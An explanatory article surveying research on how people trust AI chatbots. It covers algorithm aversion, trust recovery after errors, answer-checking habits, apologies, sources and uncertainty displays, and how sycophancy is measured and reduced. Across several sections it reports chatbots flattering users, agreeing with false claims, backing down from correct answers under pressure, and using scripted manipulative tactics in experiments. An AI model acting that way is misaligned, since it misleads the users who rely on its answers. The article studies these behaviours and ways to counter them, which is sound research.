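Most people who catch a chatbot making a mistake seem to keep using it. Many trust it less and say they check its answers when accuracy matters, but browsing records suggest that checking depends more on the person than on whether the answer is wrong. In earlier experiments, however, people often abandoned a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when its mistakes were smaller than their own.

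### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm that forecasts better than the human alternative. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies to find out what causes it. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done from information such as test scores and work experience. Beforehand, some saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model alongside the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. Later studies used a different task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers, or offered a choice between the model and another participant.

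The model forecast more accurately than people in all five studies. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's when forecasting students' success and 90% to 97% larger when ranking states. Yet participants who had seen both the model and a human make forecasts were less likely to bet on the model than those who had never seen it perform. The published statistics imply a gap of about 40 percentage points in the first study and 13 to 24 points in three others. Of the participants who saw both, 83% saw the model do better, and even among them the gap was significant in three of the four studies that measured it.

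These people still expected the model to do better than they would. In the largest study, with 1,036 people, those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to place 17. Those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own expected 16 and 9. The true figures were 6 and about 2. Seeing the errors made people's estimates more accurate, but it also made them less willing to bet on the model, even though they still expected it to win. Better-calibrated trust in a system doesn't guarantee a better decision if people forgive the alternative's mistakes more easily.

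Later research suggests that blatant mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognise, put people off more than mistakes that are equally wrong but harder to spot. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman ran four experiments for *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* and found this effect, including when a large language model made the mistakes in a reasoning task. People avoided other people who made blatant mistakes much as they avoided algorithms. A chatbot that repeats a user's own mistake may escape this reaction, since the user is unlikely to find the error blatant.

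*Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two studies of 1,199 people in which how harshly people judged an algorithm's errors depended on whether they thought a human or an algorithm normally did the job.

People are also more forgiving when they keep some control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. Chatbot users have much more freedom, since they can edit a draft, or ignore one answer and accept the next, whereas participants in the first study had to accept or reject ten forecasts at once. We should therefore expect fewer people to abandon a chatbot than a forecasting model.

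### How slowly does trust recover?

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to study how trust recovers. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer from a simulated AI and a percentage showing its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the result. Normally, the AI was right about 70% of the time, and its confidence was a good indication of whether an answer was right. But for some participants, the AI gave wrong answers with high confidence to all of questions 11 to 15.

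In the main comparison, those five answers cut the average bet from 7 cents to 5. The researchers also varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
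| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

People who had seen five misleading answers eventually judged the AI almost as accurately as people who had seen none, but they still bet about a fifth less. This caution cost them money, because someone who is right 90% of the time gains 0.8 cents on average for every extra cent they bet.

Participants bet on their own judgement of the AI's answers, so the bets don't measure only their trust in the AI. Someone certain an answer was wrong could bet 10 cents on that. A low bet therefore means the person doubted their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, perhaps because the confidence figures had misled them before. That doubt was reasonable, since nobody had told them the bad run was over. The main groups also had only about 30 people each, and because a session took about seven minutes, the game can't show whether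 the doubt would last for weeks.

Mistakes on one subject also reduced trust in answers on another. When the researchers mixed trivia with mathematics and put the confident errors in only one subject, each person's bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that subject and 0.5 cents on the other. In Lee and See's terms, trust was only partly specific. Some users will apparently trust a chatbot less on history because it is bad at arithmetic, even though it may be good at history.

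*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports a similar pattern in a prediction task. People's trust in an accurate AI generally rose as they saw results, but it dropped right after the AI did worse than they would have done alone. Their next prediction tended to be worse too.

### What people say they do about hallucinations

Outside experiments, most of the evidence is self-reported. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT's hallucinations. They recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and did not ask the main questions of five people who had never used such a chatbot. About two-thirds of the rest said they had come across a hallucination.

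When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% of participants said it was unchanged, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a large one. The 49% includes people who had been sceptical from the start, so a hallucination only confirmed what they expected. It may also include people who had never noticed one, since 18% said they hadn't experienced hallucinations and 14% weren't sure. The 31% is also hard to interpret, because the survey showed participants an example of a hallucination, and some seem to have lost trust when they saw it. One wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust", and wondered whether to stop using ChatGPT altogether.

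The most common response was checking. Of the participants, 38% said they always verified ChatGPT's answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said never. A quarter said they decided based on how serious a mistake would be. One participant trusted the information completely if it was "ok to be wrong", but only 70% to 80% if it had to be correct. Some kept ChatGPT for low-stakes questions or for polishing their own writing, and a few went back to Google for facts. Ryser and colleagues don't report anyone rephrasing the question, which some Reddit users did to test for sycophancy.

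The study concludes that people calibrate their trust to the situation, but its survey only shows that people say they do. The researchers didn't compare participants' trust with ChatGPT's accuracy on their questions, or check whether participants verified answers as much as they said. A few participants also contradicted themselves, saying they always verified ChatGPT's output but admitting that they accepted its summaries uncritically.

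### Who checks an answer?

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the answers were wrong. For example, when the question was which country has the most forest per person, the chatbot answered French Guiana, which is a French territory, not a country. Participants could question the chatbot further, click a button to search the web or use any other source. A browser extension logged the pages they opened.

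People mostly checked everything or nothing. 82 people opened ordinary websites on all six questions, 63 never did, and 54 did so on only some. Yet when asked afterwards how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions. Some of them may have meant asking the chatbot follow-up questions or using other AI tools. Even so, people may be less selective than they believe, which is a reason to be careful with the 51% in the hallucination survey.

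The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether people opened a website to check its answer (p = 0.92). People were more likely to open one if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, and much less likely if they trusted chatbots in general. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so some people may have reported low trust because their checks had turned up errors. People with high trust were more likely to question the same chatbot again, which is a poor way to catch its mistakes.

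People who trusted chatbots more did better when the study's chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out overall. Opening more websites didn't predict better results either, but the researchers had deliberately chosen questions with misleading search results, so checking may work better on ordinary ones. People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate. But individuals were no more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more than usual, so the advantage may have come from the kind of person who uses them.

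The researchers also gave about half the participants a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The rest got a neutral one. Warmth had no detectable effect on checking. When the answer was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with the chatbot (p = 0.03), enough to raise a 50% chance of agreeing to about 67%. The estimate for right answers was nearly the same size but narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may therefore make people slightly more agreeable whether or not the chatbot is right, although Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers. The evidence is modest, and warmth didn't significantly reduce accuracy.

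The participants may also have been unusual. Most people who started the survey dropped out after its introduction, which the researchers attribute to the browser extension. People willing to let researchers watch their browsing might check answers more or less often than others do.

### How can people use a tool more and trust it less?

Programmers use AI heavily and often find out whether its answers work, so they are a useful group to follow. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys them every year, and more than 49,000 took part in 2025. Its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported that use was rising while trust was falling. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, while trust in their accuracy fell from 40% to 29%. The size of that fall is uncertain because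 the survey's detailed results put trust at 33%, with 46% actively distrusting the tools' accuracy.

The 2026 survey asked developers when they trust AI. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports that almost half of respondents trusted it when they could easily verify its work, but only 6.6% trusted it for important decisions. Meanwhile, 65.9% used coding assistants or agents. Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) adds that 31% of daily users spent at least four hours a day with AI tools. These answers don't show whether trust rose or fell after 2025, because they don't measure how accurate developers think AI is overall.

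Use can rise while trust falls because a tool doesn't have to be reliable to be worth trying. Suppose a programmer needs 30 minutes to write a piece of code by hand. An AI tool can draft it in 2 minutes, and checking the draft takes another 8. If the draft is wrong, the programmer throws it away and starts again. The expected time with the tool is:

10 minutes + (chance the draft is wrong × 30 minutes)

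Suppose a programmer takes 10 minutes to get and check an AI draft, and 30 minutes to write the code without AI if the draft is wrong. If they think 90% of drafts are right, they expect to spend 13 minutes on a task. If experience lowers that estimate to 60%, they expect to spend 22 minutes, which is still less than the 30 minutes it takes without AI. The tool saves time as long as more than a third of its drafts are right. A programmer who trusts it much less than before could still sensibly use it for more tasks, particularly if drafting or checking has become faster.

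Developers' accounts fit this explanation. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a survey of 28,945 developers by the software company JetBrains. In the survey, 76% of regular AI users said they coded faster, and 58% of developers said they had to spend more time reviewing what AI produced.

The calculation assumes that people check. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), a Japanese news report, covers a Sonar survey of more than 1,100 developers. In the survey, 96% didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits from such findings, and even someone who expects one error in a hundred could say they don't "fully" trust the code. But if the figures are even roughly right, many developers are sceptical of AI code and still add some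 of it to their projects without checking it.

Part of the trend could also come from changes in who uses AI or answers the surveys. If sceptics start using a tool because their colleagues do, use rises and average trust falls without anyone changing their mind. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow recruits volunteers for its survey mainly through its own site, blog and email list. Programmers who are happy with a chatbot's answers may have less reason to visit the site and so be less likely to take part.

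### Can an apology repair trust?

When a user objects to an answer, a chatbot often apologises and offers another. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (Hill, Owen and Hough, 2026) describes research on people and robots that compared emotional responses to an error, such as apologies, with explanations and guidance. Emotional responses improved users' trust and reduced their frustration. Explanations and guidance improved their understanding and their confidence about the next task but could seem cold on their own, and combining the two approaches worked best.

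Hill and colleagues then tested whether a chatbot could follow a script for recovering from errors. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 four kinds of task, including correcting grammar and giving emotional support, and answered each reply with "I don't think that is right. Please try again." In four of the eight conversations, they also instructed the model to identify the error, reassure the user and carry on in a suitable tone. AI evaluators gave those recoveries an average score of 76.7%, compared with 48.9% for the rest.

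This experiment can't show whether such a script repairs trust, because no people took part. The evaluators who graded the scripted recoveries had seen the script, so they may have rewarded the model for following it. A more basic problem is that the researchers sent the same objection whether or not the model had made a mistake, and scored the reply on how well it identified the error. A model could have lost marks for correctly defending its first answer. Training a chatbot to score well on such a test might make it more sycophantic.

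When a chatbot apologizes only because a user objected, the apology is weak evidence that the first answer was wrong and even weaker evidence that the new one is right. Suppose a chatbot's first answers are right 80% of the time, a user objects on a hunch that is no better than chance, and the replacement for a wrong first answer is right half the time. The table compares a chatbot that usually backs down with one that usually backs down only when its first answer was wrong.

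| | Usually backs down | Backs down mainly when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Backs down when its first answer was wrong | 90% | 90% |
| Backs down when its first answer was right | 70% | 10% |
| Chance that the first answer was wrong, given that it backed down | 24% | 69% |
| Chance that the new answer is right | 12% | 35% |

An apology from the first chatbot raises the chance that its original answer was wrong only from 20% to 24%. A user who accepts the new answer replaces one that is 76% likely to be right with one that is 12% likely to be right.

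A user's objection may be good evidence that an answer is wrong, even when the chatbot's apology is not. If 20% of answers are wrong, and the user objects to half of those and a tenth of the right ones, an answer the user objects to has a 56% chance of being wrong. If the chatbot usually backs down when challenged, its apology might raise that chance only to 62%. The user may feel that the chatbot has confirmed their doubts, when nearly all the evidence came from their own knowledge.

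An apology can also suggest that the chatbot has learned something. In seven studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume algorithms can't learn from mistakes, and that emphasising an algorithm's ability to learn reduces this reluctance. But a correction in one conversation doesn't normally retrain the model behind a chatbot, so the chatbot may repeat the mistake in the next one. Users who trust it again because it seems to have learned would be misplacing their trust.

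A chatbot that stands by a correct answer gives its user better evidence but may lose the user's trust, as happened with one student in Bo and colleagues' debugging experiment.

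## What helps people trust a chatbot as much as it deserves?

Giving people accurate sources is the best-supported way to help them accept more of a chatbot's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. Explanations, confidence displays and general warnings have had less consistent effects, and some made people accept more wrong answers. People also learn which chatbots to rely on when they see the correct answers, but they rarely see these for everyday questions.

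A good intervention reduces over-reliance on a chatbot without increasing under-reliance. A warning that led people to reject everything the chatbot told them would end over-reliance, but it would also make the chatbot useless.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both. They gave 400 people two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and asked them to estimate how many beans were in two jars. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers picked good or bad advice at random. One group saw ordinary advice. The others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the answer implied but never stated. These were the results on the LSAT questions when the advice differed from a participant's first answer:

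| Advice | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 34% |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer only implied | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting reduced over-reliance by 18 percentage points but may have raised under-reliance by 14. If a chatbot were right in 80 of every 100 cases where it disagreed with a user, these rates would mean the user accepted about 4 fewer wrong answers and rejected about 11 more right ones. The rise in under-reliance wasn't statistically significant, so the true increase could be smaller.

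Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between the two kinds of mistake, and the evidence for that is weak. The p-value was 0.04, apparently from a one-sided test, and it was the only significant result among 12 comparisons of this kind. The reminder didn't significantly improve the balance in the bean-estimation task. None of the three measures significantly changed how many LSAT questions people got right.

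### Explanations and sources

An explanation might expose a bad answer by revealing a gap in the reasoning, but it can also make the answer look credible if it is fluent and detailed. A source lets the user compare the answer with something the chatbot didn't write.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of its answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

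| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 33% |
| Explanation | 83% | 22% |
| Sources | 68% | 27% |
| Explanation and sources | 77% | 20% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone made people less likely to accept wrong answers and less likely to reject right ones. People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot.

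Adding explanations to sources can be worthwhile if the chatbot is usually right, even though explanations increase over-reliance. In this experiment, people given only sources ended up with about 53% correct answers, and people given both had about 52%. If the same rates applied to a chatbot that was right 80% of the time, the figures would be 65% and 69%.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the correct answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so opening a source may not account for the whole difference.

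Some people caught errors by reading the explanation closely. For example, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

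The links in this experiment were mostly accurate and relevant, but a chatbot's citations aren't always. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier evidence that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the answer. Even accurate links could mislead if a sycophantic chatbot chose only sources that favour the user's view, as with the true examples in the rule-discovery experiment.

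### Can a chatbot tell users how sure it is?

Showing a chatbot's confidence would help users decide which answers to check if the chatbot were less confident when it was wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people and eight hard medical questions, half of which the chatbot answered incorrectly. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the chatbot's uncertainty, shown as a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each word.

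| Uncertainty display | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 17% |
| Whole answer | 55% | 23% |
| Each step | 52% | 18% |
| Each word | 57% | 11% |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the chatbot more often overall (73% against 67%), but there was no sign that it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Scores for each step made people check less. They opened the chatbot's links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and ran fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step display let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere.

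The displays may have failed because the scores contained too little information about whether an answer was correct. The researchers used ordinary methods of estimating uncertainty, which often give high confidence to wrong answers, and they didn't select questions on which the scores worked well.

How a chatbot words its uncertainty may also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective.

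Neither experiment on uncertainty displays involved a sycophantic chatbot. If a user has stated a view, the chatbot's confidence score could reflect that view as well as the evidence, so a high score wouldn't rule out sycophancy.

### Does it help to answer first?

Some interfaces have users commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a type of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people so that they think before accepting advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to safety checklists in medicine and aviation, and notes that the most effective versions also tend to frustrate people most.

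The evidence on cognitive forcing is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which it reduced over-reliance more dependably than explanations did. But the paper also cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three cognitive forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

Everyone in the LSAT experiment gave their own answer before seeing advice, yet people who saw ordinary advice still followed it 56% of the time when it was bad. No group skipped this step, so we can't tell whether answering first lowered that figure. Leaving the answer out of the advice reduced over-reliance on advice in the LSAT experiment, but people took longer. In the bean task, it reduced the share of people who made any use of good advice from 91% to 67%.

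Answering a question before consulting a sycophantic chatbot helps only if users don't tell the chatbot their answer. Suppose a user is right on 60% of two-option questions, an honest chatbot is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. If the chatbot gives the same answer without knowing the user's, that answer has a 93% chance of being correct. If it gives the other answer, the chatbot has an 86% chance of being right. But if the user reveals their answer to a chatbot that always repeats it, the answer still has only a 60% chance of being correct. An interface that asked for the user's answer and passed it to the chatbot could therefore make matters worse.

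### Warnings about the chatbot and about particular replies

A general warning tells users to be careful throughout a conversation. In the experiment on personal conflicts by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, a banner about sycophancy slightly reduced trust but didn't reliably reduce the chatbot's influence. Every group used a sycophantic chatbot, so lower trust was justified, but we can't tell whether the banner would also reduce trust in an honest one. The researchers cite a similar result in political discussions, where warnings failed to prevent overconfidence. They suggest that people may accept that a chatbot flatters others while doubting that it flatters them.

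General warnings about errors haven't worked much better. The reminder in the LSAT experiment may have helped a little, but *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which such warnings were ineffective.

A warning about a particular reply is harder to dismiss as somebody else's problem. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a monitor, separate from the chatbot, that used an animated dog to alert people to five manipulative tactics. These included sycophancy and favouring one brand over another. They had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot that used each tactic twice. The researchers then measured how often people went along with its suggestions at those points:

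| Condition | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing plus a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Alert that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alert that required a written reply | 63.0% |

The dismissible alert made a significant difference compared with no warning (p = 0.004). For example, 50% of people without a warning chose a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who got dismissible alerts. The alert that required a written reply didn't differ significantly from either no warning or the dismissible alert.

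The alerts changed people's choices but didn't make them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Sycophancy was especially hard to spot. When the chatbot complimented people's taste and then made a suggestion, they followed it 77% of the time but flagged the message only 4% of the time.

This is the most encouraging result for warnings, but it doesn't establish that they improved calibration. A suggestion that follows a compliment may be good, so accepting it isn't always over-reliance. The measure also covered only the manipulative messages, so we don't know whether people with alerts rejected good suggestions elsewhere. They may have, because about 4 of the roughly 13 alerts each person saw were for messages that the researchers hadn't scripted as manipulative. Each group had only 30 people. The main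 result also combines all five tactics, so the alerts may have worked better or worse against sycophancy than that result suggests.

### Asking instead of telling

Users can also make sycophancy less likely by changing how they phrase a request. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They took 40 yes-or-no questions that reasonable people could disagree about, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each question in ten ways, as plain statements, beliefs ("I believe that...") and convictions ("I am convinced that..."). Some versions attributed the view to "the user" instead of "I", and half denied the claim.

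This gave 440 prompts, and the researchers collected ten replies to each prompt from each of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two AI graders scored every reply from 0 to 15 for sycophancy, which included flattery, excessive agreement and avoidance of disagreement. Replies to questions scored close to zero. Replies to the other prompts scored 24 percentage points higher on the grading scale, which would be about 3.6 points out of 15. Sycophancy also rose with the user's apparent certainty and was higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes".

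Part of the gap between questions and statements may come from the scoring. A plain question doesn't reveal a view, so a grader can find little agreement or flattery in the reply. The differences between beliefs and plain statements are harder to explain this way, because both contain a claim the model can agree with.

The researchers also tried having a model turn statements into questions before answering. Their published coefficients imply these reductions in the odds that a reply would get a higher sycophancy score:

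| Measure | Reduction in odds |
|---|---|
| A separate model rewrites the statement as a question | 81% |
| The same model rewrites it, then answers | 62% |
| The model gets an instruction not to be sycophantic | 46% |

The experiment measured how models behave, not whether users trust them appropriately. It used single replies to artificial prompts on topics without clear answers, so it can't show whether asking questions makes a chatbot more accurate. But the Donne example suggests that phrasing can affect factual answers too, since the chatbot could name the poet when the user simply asked who wrote the poem.

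The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary advises users to ask "Is X true?" instead of writing "I believe X is true". Someone who wants an independent opinion could write down their own answer, ask a neutral question, and compare the chatbot's answer with theirs before revealing what they think. They could then check a source if the answers differ or the decision is important.

When a decision has no correct answer, users may benefit from asking the chatbot for the case against the option they prefer. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, even the ordinary chatbot favoured the user's initial leaning, so users can't count on hearing both sides unless they ask.

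### Training models to agree less

Developers can reduce sycophancy in the model itself, which also protects people who never notice it. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes an early attempt with Google's PaLM models. At first, the models would agree with plainly false sums if the user did, even when they could recognise the sums as false. Further training on artificially generated examples made them less likely to follow a user's incorrect opinion, and it worked best when the researchers first removed claims the model couldn't judge for itself.

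Another approach changes what training rewards. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* describes a method that looks for signs of sycophancy inside the preference model that scores a chatbot's answers, and lowers an answer's score when it finds them. The method made several open models less sycophantic.

OpenAI has also trained against sycophancy directly. Its GPT-5 system card, cited in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), describes a training reward meant to reduce it. Dubois and colleagues' results are consistent with some progress. Their coefficients imply that, compared with GPT-4o, the odds of a higher sycophancy score were about a fifth as large for GPT-5 and about a third as large for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the reward contributed. Newer models had replaced all three by late 2026.

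It may be difficult to make chatbots less agreeable while keeping their tone considerate. Training models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy, according to the title of a 2026 *Nature* paper cited by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues. But a reply can be both warm and honest. In the pregnancy announcement experiment, a warm reply that told the writer he was wrong earned about as much moral trust as one that took his side. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that models could also present several perspectives, or ask questions that help users think through a conflict before offering any validation.

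### Would less agreeable chatbots lose users?

A less sycophantic chatbot could lose users who want personal advice to a more flattering competitor, since Cheng and colleagues found that people were more eager to return to a chatbot that took their side. But Conlon and Schwardmann found no gain in repeat use when they made an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic, so developers could at least avoid adding more sycophancy.

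Measures that improve the calibration of users' trust can also please them. In the experiment with Theta, adding sources to a correct answer raised people's ratings of how well it was justified from 2.6 to 4.5 out of 7, and of how useful it was as a basis for action from 2.6 to 4.9. A developer who wants to keep users while making a chatbot less agreeable could therefore make its corrections easier to check.

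If some people do leave, their trust won't necessarily become better calibrated, because they may switch to a chatbot that agrees with them more. A company can improve its own chatbot's answers, but the users who most want agreement may still go to a competitor.

### Can a chatbot disagree too much?

The opposite objection is that training against sycophancy could produce a chatbot that contradicts people needlessly. Needless contradiction can mislead people too, as when the language models in Jones and colleagues' experiments talked people out of correct answers. It also makes the chatbot's disagreement less informative.

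Suppose a user's suggestions are right 70% of the time. The table shows how likely a suggestion is to be right, given how each of three chatbots responds to it.

| Chatbot | Right suggestions it disputes | Wrong suggestions it disputes | Chance of being right if it agrees | Chance of being right if it objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 5% | 40% | 79% | 23% |
| Contrarian | 40% | 95% | 97% | 50% |
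| Selective | 5% | 90% | 96% | 11% |

The contrarian chatbot's agreement is strong evidence that an idea is correct, but an idea it objects to is as likely to be right as wrong. Someone who abandoned every idea it objected to would be abandoning a correct one half the time. The selective chatbot is more useful because both its agreement and its objections are evidence of whether an idea is correct.

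Current ways of reducing sycophancy don't always get models to resist unsupported pressure while still responding to good reasons. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes a test that challenges a model's answer either with pressure but no evidence or with a good reason to change it. Several methods made models better at handling one kind of challenge and worse at handling the other, even when the researchers tried to improve both together.

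One reason may be that the two behaviours partly depend on the same components inside a model. The overlap varied between models and tasks, and one attempt to adjust the behaviours separately modestly improved some models, so overcorrection isn't inevitable. But a developer who measures only how often a model gives way could mistake a more stubborn model for a better one.

Emotional support raises a similar problem. Dubois and colleagues warn that reducing sycophancy too aggressively could remove appropriate empathy, and that rewriting a person's statement as a question could change its meaning. Someone who writes "I believe my father is dying" may want comfort, and a chatbot that turned this into a question about the father's prognosis would misunderstand them.
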